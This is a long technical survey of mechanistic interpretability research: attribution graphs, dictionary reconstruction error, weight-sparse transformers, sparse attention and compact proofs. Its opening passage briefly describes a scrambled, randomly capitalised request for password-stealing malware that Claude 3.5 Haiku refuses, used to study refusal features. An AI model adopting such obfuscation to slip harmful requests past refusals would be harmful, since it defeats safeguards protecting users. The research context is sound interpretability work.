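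Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt, written with scrambled letters and random capitals, that asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware for finding passwords. The model refuses. Features related to refusal are active just before its reply begins, so the graph should trace them back to whatever in the request activated them.

The model must have extracted enough from the scrambled text to treat it as harmful, but the graph doesn't show how, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, where the trace stops. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the prompt is very unlike typical text, so the dictionary probably had little chance to learn suitable features.

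An attribution graph can have few feature nodes even when the model's computation is complex, because the dictionary may represent the prompt badly. Node counts are therefore only comparable between graphs with similar error scores.

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight on only about a quarter of their prompts, and they caution that even these successful cases capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also acknowledge that their published examples are a biased sample. We can therefore infer little from the sizes of those graphs about the other three quarters of the prompts, where a complete account might be much larger.

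Errors can also make a negative result ambiguous. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, it sometimes represents the final word of a line before starting the line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for these planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

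### A choice made by attention

The second failed case is a multiple-choice question asking when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers B. In the graph, features for the letter B on the option itself lead to the output "B", with little in between. The graph doesn't show why the model read from option B instead of A or C.

Investigating further, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that are active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. They affect it by attracting attention, which the graph cannot represent.

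Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. A head's attention score for a pair of positions is a product of the residual streams at the two positions, with a fixed matrix W between them. If a dictionary splits each stream into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ · vᵢᵀWvⱼ + terms involving constants and errors

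Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the attending position, and aⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the position it attends to. A large positive term means that this pair of features strongly raises the head's attention score between the two positions. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions, after the query and key.

They also needed to know which heads carry each edge of the graph. Between distant layers this is impractical, because information can pass through a different head in each layer or skip the layer altogether. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13⁵ = 371,293 possible routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge can then pass through at most one head at a time, and the contribution of head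 h to the edge from feature s to feature t is

aₛaₜ · (vₜᵀOₕVₕvₛ) × attentionₕ(pₛ, pₜ)

where Vₕ and Oₕ are the head's value and output matrices, and the last factor is the attention it pays from t's position to s's. In exchange, the edges through the MLP blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for the particular prompt.

On the multiple-choice question, the QK attributions supplied most of the missing explanation. A fairly small set of heads carries the letter B to the output. These heads tend to attend to "correct answer" features in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by suppressing the features on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that the results supported it.

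The new graph explains how the model selected the letter, but leaves much of the factual recall unexplained, including how the model identified 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war in the question. Kamath and colleagues could not trace this step further because error nodes hide the inputs from the other tokens.

The method explains attention scores but not the competition between positions that turns those scores into an attention pattern, so researchers have to investigate by hand why a head ignored other positions. Kamath and colleagues tried two extensions of the transcoder graphs that would have kept the MLP edges linear, but errors built up across layers and error nodes dominated the results.

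The number of feature pairs also makes attention heads hard to explain. With 100 active features at each position, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions, and many of them matter at once. In a prompt where the model has to repeat the name "Aunt Mary Sue", some heads match "Mary" with the token after an earlier "Mary", and separately match features for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues call even this description a dramatic oversimplification. To change the model's answer in the simpler "Aunt Sally" example, they had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention fixed, probably because those heads otherwise compensate, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small.

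### Three explanations of the remainder

The dictionaries may be too small, features may be the wrong units, or the model's computation may have no short description. These explanations imply different results as dictionaries grow.

| Explanation | Reconstruction error | Number of units in a good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary is too small | keeps falling as it learns rarer features | levels off once the dictionary has the features the prompt needs |
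| Features are the wrong units | stops falling, or falls mainly because features split | keeps rising, but another kind of unit would need fewer |
| There is no short description | can keep falling | keeps rising with every kind of unit |

More than one of them could be true, perhaps for different prompts or different parts of the model.

### Larger dictionaries

Ameisen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries reconstructed both models better and had features that scored higher on automated interpretability tests. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, both the error and the number of active features fell as the dictionaries grew. The graph scores also improved with dictionary size, but with diminishing returns.

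Diminishing returns do not by themselves show that some error is permanent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work through a simple model in which a dictionary learns features in order of frequency. If the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), the part of the error that more features can remove shrinks as

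error ∝ N^−α

where N is the size of the dictionary. With α = 0.5, halving this error takes four times as many features. Progress is slow because the remaining features are rare, but every feature that the dictionary adds is real.

The picture changes if some of the model's features have several dimensions. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle. A dictionary could describe the circle with a few features, or reduce its error slightly by covering it with dozens, each active on a short arc. Michaud and colleagues assume that the error on such a feature falls as n^−β when the dictionary spends n of its own features on it. If β is smaller than α, the number of distinct features D that the dictionary finds grows as

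D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation with a single common multi-dimensional feature, a dictionary with 100 million entries found just 3 million features.

Graphs from such a dictionary could gain nodes each time the dictionary grows without explaining anything new. Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for saying "during" became more specific in larger dictionaries. This fits that account, but it could also mean that the larger dictionaries captured real distinctions between contexts. Michaud and colleagues do not settle which is more common. In their toy experiments, dictionaries stopped subdividing early when the points varied in distance from the centre, so the problem may be minor in practice.

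Perturbation experiments give stronger evidence against relying on size. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared the effects in later layers. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so the replacement model probably got the magnitudes of the effects about right at this stage and their directions somewhat wrong.

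The discrepancies then compounded from layer to layer. The directions became gradually less accurate, and the magnitudes became badly wrong. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on magnitude. If the only problem were that the dictionary was too small, a larger one should have imitated the model's mechanism better. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the magnitude errors come partly from holding the normalisation factors fixed, which would be a fault of the replacement model and not of the features. That would not explain the small loss of accuracy in direction.

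Their other interventions also suggest that the features capture only part of a mechanism. Setting a group of features to zero often did not change the model's answer, and the researchers had to push the features to negative values to see a clear effect.

### The structure of the error

If the error consists of features that the dictionary has not learned yet, it should be possible to recover much of it from the activation with a linear map. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For an activation x and its reconstruction SAE(x), they fitted a matrix B that predicts the error as well as possible, which splits it into two parts:

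x − SAE(x) = Bx + nonlinear error

The linear map predicted about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. A similar method predicted the size of the error better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. The tokens with large errors were mostly the same for larger and smaller dictionaries.

When the number of active features per token was fixed, the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew in the middle layers of both Gemma models, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. If this trend continues, a larger dictionary of the same kind would never remove the nonlinear part. In some other layers, the nonlinear part did fall somewhat with dictionary size, although few dictionaries were available there.

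Engels and colleagues then trained new autoencoders separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear part may still contain some ordinary features. Leaving it out harmed the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so the model does use it.

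A better way of choosing the active features cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Allowing more active features per token reduced the nonlinear part, so its apparent floor depends on how sparse the explanation has to be. Going below that floor would take larger graphs.

Later work supports a mixture of causes. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone. They left a smaller error than a general-purpose set of dictionaries did, and that error was harder to predict linearly. This suggests that part of the linearly predictable error consists of specialised features that a narrower dictionary can learn but a general one has no room for. The rest of that error seems to need a different remedy.

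*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) examines which features even an optimal dictionary can omit. Such a dictionary can omit a feature that varies widely while the dictionary's own features are inactive. If it has a feature for dogs, it cannot omit one for Labradors in this way, because the Labrador feature is never active without the dog feature. Instead, it mixes the Labrador direction into the dog feature. The label "dog" would then be too coarse, even if the feature looks easy to interpret. Autoencoders trained on web text also violated the paper's conditions for an optimal dictionary when tested on code, so unfamiliar text may cause similar problems in the malware example.

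All this evidence about structure in the error comes from sparse autoencoders, and the split between linear and nonlinear error may differ in the transcoders behind attribution graphs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes predictable structure in the error from a floor fitted to a scaling curve, since the two measure different properties. Neither proves that the remaining error is impossible to explain.

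### Other units

Low reconstruction error does not guarantee that a dictionary has found the features the model uses. Shi and colleagues review a synthetic test in which the true features were 3,200 known directions. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 had a close match in the dictionary. Another type recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting, so sparse dictionaries do not always fail this way.

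If features are the wrong units, better units should make explanations shorter. Kamath and colleagues' work on attention contains a possible example. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The researchers found no clear sign that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the stated one.

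The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. A graph of features with fixed attention would show two unrelated sets of nodes for these questions, but a description based on heads can cover both with one mechanism. It is still unclear how many other kinds of statement the heads can check.

A more direct test divides up the model's weights instead of its activations. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) did this for a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. The method splits the weight matrices into components that each read one direction and write another. It looks for components that can be ablated in any combination, wherever they are unimportant, without changing the output. The main run had 38,912 components available, and others had between half and four times as many. Every run used roughly 6,500 to 7,000 of them. In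 transcoders trained for comparison, the number of features in use rose with the size of the dictionary.

This is the best evidence so far that some of the growth in feature counts comes from the dictionary rather than the model. A count that stays the same when the researcher changes the settings is a much better measure of size than most measures used in circuit research. However, the method did not fully meet its own standard. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful combinations of components marked as unimportant, and after 320 steps they could still drastically change the output by ablating them. The model they studied is also far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and nobody outside the original team has audited the results.

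### No short description

The remaining possibility is that the model's behaviour depends on so many separate details that no choice of units gives a short account. Lindsey and colleagues come close to this view, reporting massive complexity, even in simple contexts, as their most consistent finding. Almost every prompt they studied involved several mechanisms working in parallel. Two other findings also support this possibility, namely that many feature pairs contribute to a single attention pattern and that reducing the nonlinear error took more active features.

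A shorter description in other units may still exist, and failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same addition features for written sums and for other texts that require adding. It also relies more on features shared between languages than a smaller, less capable model does. Such shared features shorten a description that covers many tasks, although the graph for any single prompt may be no smaller.

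The failed cases do not require this explanation either. Missing features could account for the malware example, and fixed attention patterns account for much of the multiple-choice example. Repeating the weight decomposition in models of several sizes would be more informative. If the number of components in use stayed stable within each model but rose steeply with model size, the growth would be hard to attribute to the size of the dictionary.

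## Networks trained to have small circuits

The studies so far used existing trained models, so size, capability and task often changed together. Researchers can instead train networks to use fewer connections, then measure how capability and circuit size change. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They measured capability by pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. At equal loss, the circuits in their sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense one.

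### Keeping most weights at zero

In a dense transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every channel (coordinate) of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues train transformers with only a fixed number of nonzero weights. After each training step, they keep the weights with the largest magnitudes in every matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough.

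Training starts with a dense model and usually reduces the number of nonzero weights steadily over the first half. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where blocks read, write or compute. One dense component remains, a table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

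### How pruning isolates a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. In a third, the correct continuation depends on whether a variable defined earlier is a set or a string.

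For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The search learns an on/off mask for every node by minimising

task loss + λ × number of nodes kept

where λ sets the penalty on size. Nodes outside the circuit stay fixed at their average activation over the pretraining data. Results depended heavily on the search settings, so the researchers ran 256 searches for each combination of model and task. The learned masks gave far smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their estimated effect.

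The nodes are much smaller units than attention heads. Each is one neuron, one query, key or value channel inside a head, or one channel through which a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. In the GPT-2 Small graphs, one edge could represent thousands of weights, so edge counts in those graphs are not comparable with the counts here. A model's circuit size is the geometric mean of its edge counts over the tasks.

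### The circuit for closing a quotation mark

The smallest circuit that Gao and colleagues describe in full has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The code contains a string that opens with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. It does this in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block produce two signals at the opening mark. One signal is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
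2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, so the final position attends to the opening mark. The head uses the second signal as its value and copies it to the final position, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The head's query hardly depends on the text. Replacing it with a constant raised pretraining loss less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero did. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to this circuit. A researcher could plausibly examine all 41 to learn what else these parts do, which would be impractical for a typical neuron in a dense model.

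Counting nested brackets takes a less tidy mechanism. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, so

depth signal ∝ number of opening brackets ÷ number of tokens

A second head responds if the signal is high enough, and the model then closes the list with two brackets. If this explanation is right, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model treat a flat list as nested, and a very long nested list should dilute the signal until the model treats it as flat. Gao and colleagues observed both errors, which is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small edge count.

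The simplified bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and the researchers rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate for redundant parts. They also removed unnecessary nodes by hand from the circuits they interpreted, and chose the three tasks because they seemed simple. These diagrams are therefore smaller than the circuits an automatic search would typically return.

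Each remaining connection may also be easier to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of nonzero weights have individually interpretable roles, far more than in dense models. A circuit with fewer edges could then have a shorter explanation both because it has fewer parts and because each part takes less to describe.

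### Sparse and dense models at equal loss

The 16-fold difference held at every task loss that Gao and colleagues tested, so it does not come from allowing the sparse circuits to perform worse. In a reverse test, ablating only the circuit's nodes in the sparse model severely damaged performance on the task.

Part of the difference comes from how Gao and colleagues count edges. Their search removes nodes, and every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes counts as an edge, however little it contributes. If a dense circuit keeps 100 channels and 100 neurons that read from them, it has 10,000 edges between the two groups. A sparse circuit with the same nodes but only one in 100 weights nonzero would have about 100. Many of the dense circuit's edges may be unnecessary, so a search that removed edges individually might narrow the gap. Gao and colleagues would prefer to prune edges directly.

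A replication that counted nodes suggests that sparse training leads to circuits with fewer nodes as well as fewer edges. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer models on simple stories and compared circuits at equal task loss. The sparse models had smaller circuits for choosing a pronoun and for a simplified version of IOI. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the reduction was more modest.

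These results suggest that the task does not require a circuit as large as the one in an ordinary model, since another model with the same overall capability can do it with a much smaller one. Ordinary training does not penalise large circuits, and superposition lets a model make better use of limited width. But the sparse models are much wider, so the experiment does not show that a dense model could have equally small circuits without becoming wider or losing capability.

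### Sparsity, width and capability

Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights, out of totals ranging from roughly ten million to a billion. The relation between capability and circuit size depended on what they changed.

| Change | Held fixed | Capability | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow more nonzero weights | total weights | rises | grows |
| Make the model wider | nonzero weights | rises | shrinks |
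| Train on more text | model design | rises | generally grows |
| Replace dense weights with sparse ones | pretraining loss | stays the same | shrinks about 16-fold |

In the first row, the total number of weights is fixed, and forcing more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model improves both measures, because each neuron has fewer connections and training can place them in more ways. A more capable model can therefore have larger circuits if it is less sparse, or smaller ones if it is wider.

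A wider model can take more information to describe in full, even though its circuit for any one task is smaller. Specifying which weights are nonzero takes roughly L₀ log N bits, where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total number of weights. Quadrupling N therefore adds about two bits for each nonzero weight.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, found a similar exchange between width and sparsity when they restricted activations instead of weights. In their main model, a five-layer transformer trained on children's stories, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block can be active at a token. Across 35 models, they fitted validation loss with

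loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the relative width of the MLP blocks and K is the number of neurons allowed to be active. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss unchanged. Their main model is eight times as wide as the dense model with which they matched its loss.

Korznikov and colleagues also searched for circuits on 15 individual prompts in the main model. For 14 of these, at most 50 neurons recovered 95% of the probability of the model's answer, and the median circuit had 12. These counts cover only neurons and single prompts, and the researchers give no dense baseline for circuit size. They did train a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, and found that each dense neuron combined the work of about 150 sparse neurons. Similar computations can therefore take very different forms depending on how many units are available.

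Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, varied capability through training. They trained models of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short proofs written in Lean, a formal proof language, first with supervised training and then with reinforcement learning on proofs that combine several rules. Models whose supervised training had covered both simple and combined proofs ended with the highest accuracy on combined proofs, and their most compact circuits contained the smallest share of the model's nodes. The comparison is confounded because weaker models had less correct behaviour for a circuit to reproduce, but it is another case where greater capability did not come with a larger circuit.

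In these stronger models, 16% to 34% of the nodes in a circuit for the harder, combined proofs were absent from the circuits for the corresponding simple proofs. Removing these extra nodes from one sparse model reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simple proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. Combining known steps can therefore require nodes that the simple proofs don't need, even if the whole circuit stays small.

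### Limits of scale and task

Gao and colleagues report difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping circuits interpretable. For comparison, GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters. Sheng and Fu's model with 75% of its weights at zero has about 104 million nonzero weights, but it is much less sparse than Gao and colleagues' models and learned only nine kinds of synthetic proof, so it does not show that Gao and colleagues' method works on general text at that scale. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitations.

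Larger experiments are difficult because a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as a dense model of similar capability. GPUs are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros prevent them from using that speed. Gao and colleagues estimate that an H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in its dense matrix units, compared with about 60 trillion elsewhere on the chip. Better software could improve efficiency, but they do not expect sparse models of this kind to match dense ones.

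The tasks are also narrow. Each has two possible answers and a simple rule, whereas a model writing a program must combine many such rules. Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models, even under optimistic assumptions. The circuits for their harder tasks already include nodes that mix several concepts. The experiments therefore show that training can greatly reduce circuit size on simple tasks, but they do not establish how small a circuit for a complex task could be.

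### Doubts about the pruned circuits

A search can find a small circuit that does the task differently from the full model. Drori showed this with a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a sentence about a boy with "is" and one about a girl with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the original model is unlikely to have learned such a rule. The circuit was larger than the one for the ordinary pronoun task, which had about 10 nodes, but it was still small enough to be mistaken for a mechanism the full model uses.

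In other circuits, pruning changed what the model's parts did. In the original model, one head found a person's name by attending to it. In the pruned model, the same head attended equally to every token and relied on value channels that were active almost only on names. Pruning also changed what some nodes represented. The search found a way to get the right answer from the available parts, but it left out a step that the original model used.

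In the simplified IOI task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with a pronoun for the first person. The two people in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. Of 100 searches on one model, 77 reached the required loss, but many of these found only this shortcut. When both people had the same gender, the shortcut circuits failed, while the original model was right 81% of the time.

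Drori mostly replaced removed activations with zero, which usually gave much smaller circuits than replacing them with averages. With averages, the pronoun circuit had about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues used averages, so their circuits may be less affected. The normalisation before the output can also cause errors, because it can amplify a weak signal once most other activity is gone. Holding the scaling factors at their original values made the circuits much larger but did not reliably prevent the shortcut.

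Drori points out that these are failures of the search, not of sparse training itself. They also do not by themselves explain the 16-fold difference, since Gao and colleagues used the same search on both kinds of model. But the ratio could change under a stricter test if one kind of model has more shortcuts than the other. One commenter on the replication proposed letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate, so that a circuit could not depend on a convenient combination of ablations.

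### Bridges between sparse and dense models

Even a faithful circuit in a sparse model might be poor evidence of how a dense model does the same task. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models have difficulty with mostly the same tokens. Their losses on individual tokens had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random starting points. But two models can make similar predictions through different mechanisms.

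To connect the sparse and dense models' mechanisms more closely, they trained sparse models alongside maps called bridges. Before each attention or MLP block, one map converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. Training encourages accurate conversion in both directions and encourages the combined network to reproduce the dense model's predictions when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. The sparse model therefore has to represent useful information at roughly the same stage as the dense one.

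In a test on the quotation-mark task, the researchers gave both four-layer models a string that opened with a double mark. They changed the value of one channel in the sparse model to resemble its value for a single mark, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon also rose, but less steeply.

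These results show that a direction found through the sparse model can control the relevant behaviour in the dense one, but not that both models compute it through the same steps. They also do not measure the dense model's circuit. The representations match partly because of joint training. A stronger test would use a sparse circuit to predict an unexpected mistake in the dense model, as the bracket circuit was used to predict one in the model it came from.

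Without bridges, there is less reason to expect the parts of dense and sparse models to correspond. Sheng and Fu compared circuits from dense models with circuits from sparse models, in which 75% of the weights are zero. They grouped connections by layer, component type and role, and measured the overlap between the ten most important groups. This overlap averaged 0.163 on proofs that both models solved, close to the random baseline of 0.155. The overlap between important attention heads first appeared much higher, at 0.666, but fell to 0.028 when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random. In a paired example, the two models followed a broadly similar path through different components, so the low overlap does not rule out a shared algorithm.

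### Sparse attention added after training

Another approach starts with an existing dense model and makes only its attention sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to each connection between two tokens in an attention head. The probability that the gate opens depends on the query qᵢ and key kⱼ:

P(gate open) = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

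where σ converts any number into a probability. Further training then reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss close to its original value. If the loss rises above a set limit, the training procedure puts more weight on prediction, and if it falls below the limit, more weight on closing gates.

| | GPT-2 Small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
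| Target loss after sparse training | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their target, and OLMo-7B largely kept its performance on a range of benchmarks. The method reaches a much larger scale than weight-sparse training because it starts from a capable model and keeps most of the architecture unchanged.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the components needed to recover 90% of the logit difference on tasks including IOI and greater-than. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. In GPT-2 Small, copying a letter from a repeated sequence took 61 heads before sparse training and 9 afterwards. The loss barely changed, so the extra heads were not necessary for the model's capability.

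The reduction in connections is partly automatic, because closed gates cannot contribute to a circuit. The reduction in heads is more informative, but Draye and colleagues scored heads one at a time, which can overstate circuit size, as EAP can. Some of the difference between 61 and 9 heads may therefore arise only because the sparse model is easier to search.

Sparse attention also makes it easier to trace which attention heads carry the connections between features, which attribution graphs usually leave out. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the sparse and dense versions of GPT-2 Small. The sparse model needed, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs than the dense model to account for 90% of a connection's strength. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the effect from the features for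 "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the dense model. The MLP blocks are still dense, so the method needs transcoders to divide their computation into features.

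## Theoretical measures of explanation length

A list of a circuit's nodes and edges shows where a computation happens. An explanation also has to describe what each part does, which can take far more information. We can measure both in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options.

### Naming a circuit and describing it

ACDC's greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Small has 68 edges. Picking them out of the model's 32,491 edges takes

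log₂(number of ways to choose 68 edges from 32,491) ≈ 700 bits

or about as much as one line of text. Naming the 26 heads of the IOI circuit among the model's 144 takes only about 95 bits.

Describing those heads takes much more information than naming them. Each head has query, key, value and output matrices, which convert between the residual stream's 768 coordinates and the head's 64 coordinates. That makes 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights per head, and about 5.1 million for all 26. At 16 bits per weight, the total is 82 million bits, more than 800,000 times the information needed to name the heads. Some of the weights are redundant, because only the products of certain pairs of matrices affect what a head does, but removing this redundancy saves only about 4%.

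A full explanation has to list these weights or replace them with something shorter, such as "this head copies the name it attends to". The shorter statement is an approximation, so its value depends on how much of the head's behaviour it gets wrong.

Circuits with the same number of heads can also have different numbers of weights in different models. The residual stream of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 coordinates, so each head has 409,600 weights, and a circuit of 26 heads would have about 10.6 million, roughly twice as many as in GPT-2 small. Naming 68 edges would take about 1,100 bits in GPT-2 XL instead of 700, because there are more edges to choose from.

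### Compact proofs

We can measure how much an explanation achieves by turning it into a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running the model on every possible input would prove this, but the proof would be extremely long. If we understand how the model works, we should be able to skip most of those inputs.

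Gross and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention head and no MLP block to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They trained it from 151 random starting points, and on average the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. The head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in that number, and the head copies what it attends to.

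Each proof combines a calculation on a particular model's weights with a general argument that the result can never exceed the model's true accuracy. Nearly all of a proof's length is in the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measured length by the number of arithmetic operations. They wrote 102 proof strategies, and the table gives average results for four of them.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proven | Numbers left unexplained |
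|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also group similar cases and assume the worst in each group | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also approximate the attention scores and the path around the head | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |

The second strategy compares each sequence with simpler ones that have the same largest number, the same final number and at most one other number. Because of the way attention averages its inputs, a model that gets all the relevant simple sequences right must also get the original right. This makes the proof about four million times shorter, while the proven accuracy falls by less than five percentage points. The third strategy uses the fact that the head's attention to a number depends almost entirely on the number's size. This makes the proof another 16 times shorter,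 but the proven accuracy is only 70%.

These proofs resemble the ablation tests used on circuits, except that a proof must hold even if the unexplained parts take their worst-case values.

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to read off the model to describe its behaviour fully, assuming the explanation's structure is correct. With no explanation, there are 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The model has 8,320 weights, or about 2¹³. Even the strategies that leave the fewest numbers unexplained leave about 2¹², half as many as there are weights. By this measure, the explanations are far shorter than a table of the model's behaviour but not much shorter than a list of its weights.

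Copying was one step that Gross and colleagues could not shorten much. The model copies 64 different numbers using vectors with only 32 coordinates, and the researchers did not understand how it does this well enough to avoid multiplying out the matrices. They generally found that the parts of a proof they could not shorten corresponded to the parts of the model they did not understand.

The accuracy a proof guarantees also depends on how faithful the explanation is. Some of the shorter proofs assume that attention scores follow a single pattern, determined by the size of the number attended to. In models that fit this assumption more closely, proofs of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy. The guarantee can therefore be used to grade the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose because they can assess the accuracy and simplicity of explanations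 obtained by any method.

### Errors that add up

Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors were the main obstacle to shorter proofs. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and replacing the finished table with its main pattern causes little error. Simplifying each matrix separately, without multiplying them out, would take less computation, but the proof would then have to allow for the worst way the separate errors could combine. This worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

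If 10,000 independent errors of size ε have random signs, they typically add up to about 100ε, but a proof that cannot rule out errors with the same sign has to allow for 10,000ε, which is 100 times larger. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across a network. If they are right, a rigorous explanation could get longer as a network gains components, even if the main mechanism stays the same.

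*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) searched small image classifiers for circuits whose outputs provably stay close to the model's for every image within a small distance of the test images. Circuits found by testing on samples met this standard 10% to 47% of the time, depending on the dataset. The circuits with a guarantee were only 2% to 26% larger, but each search took 3 to 50 minutes instead of less than a second.

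### Surprise accounting

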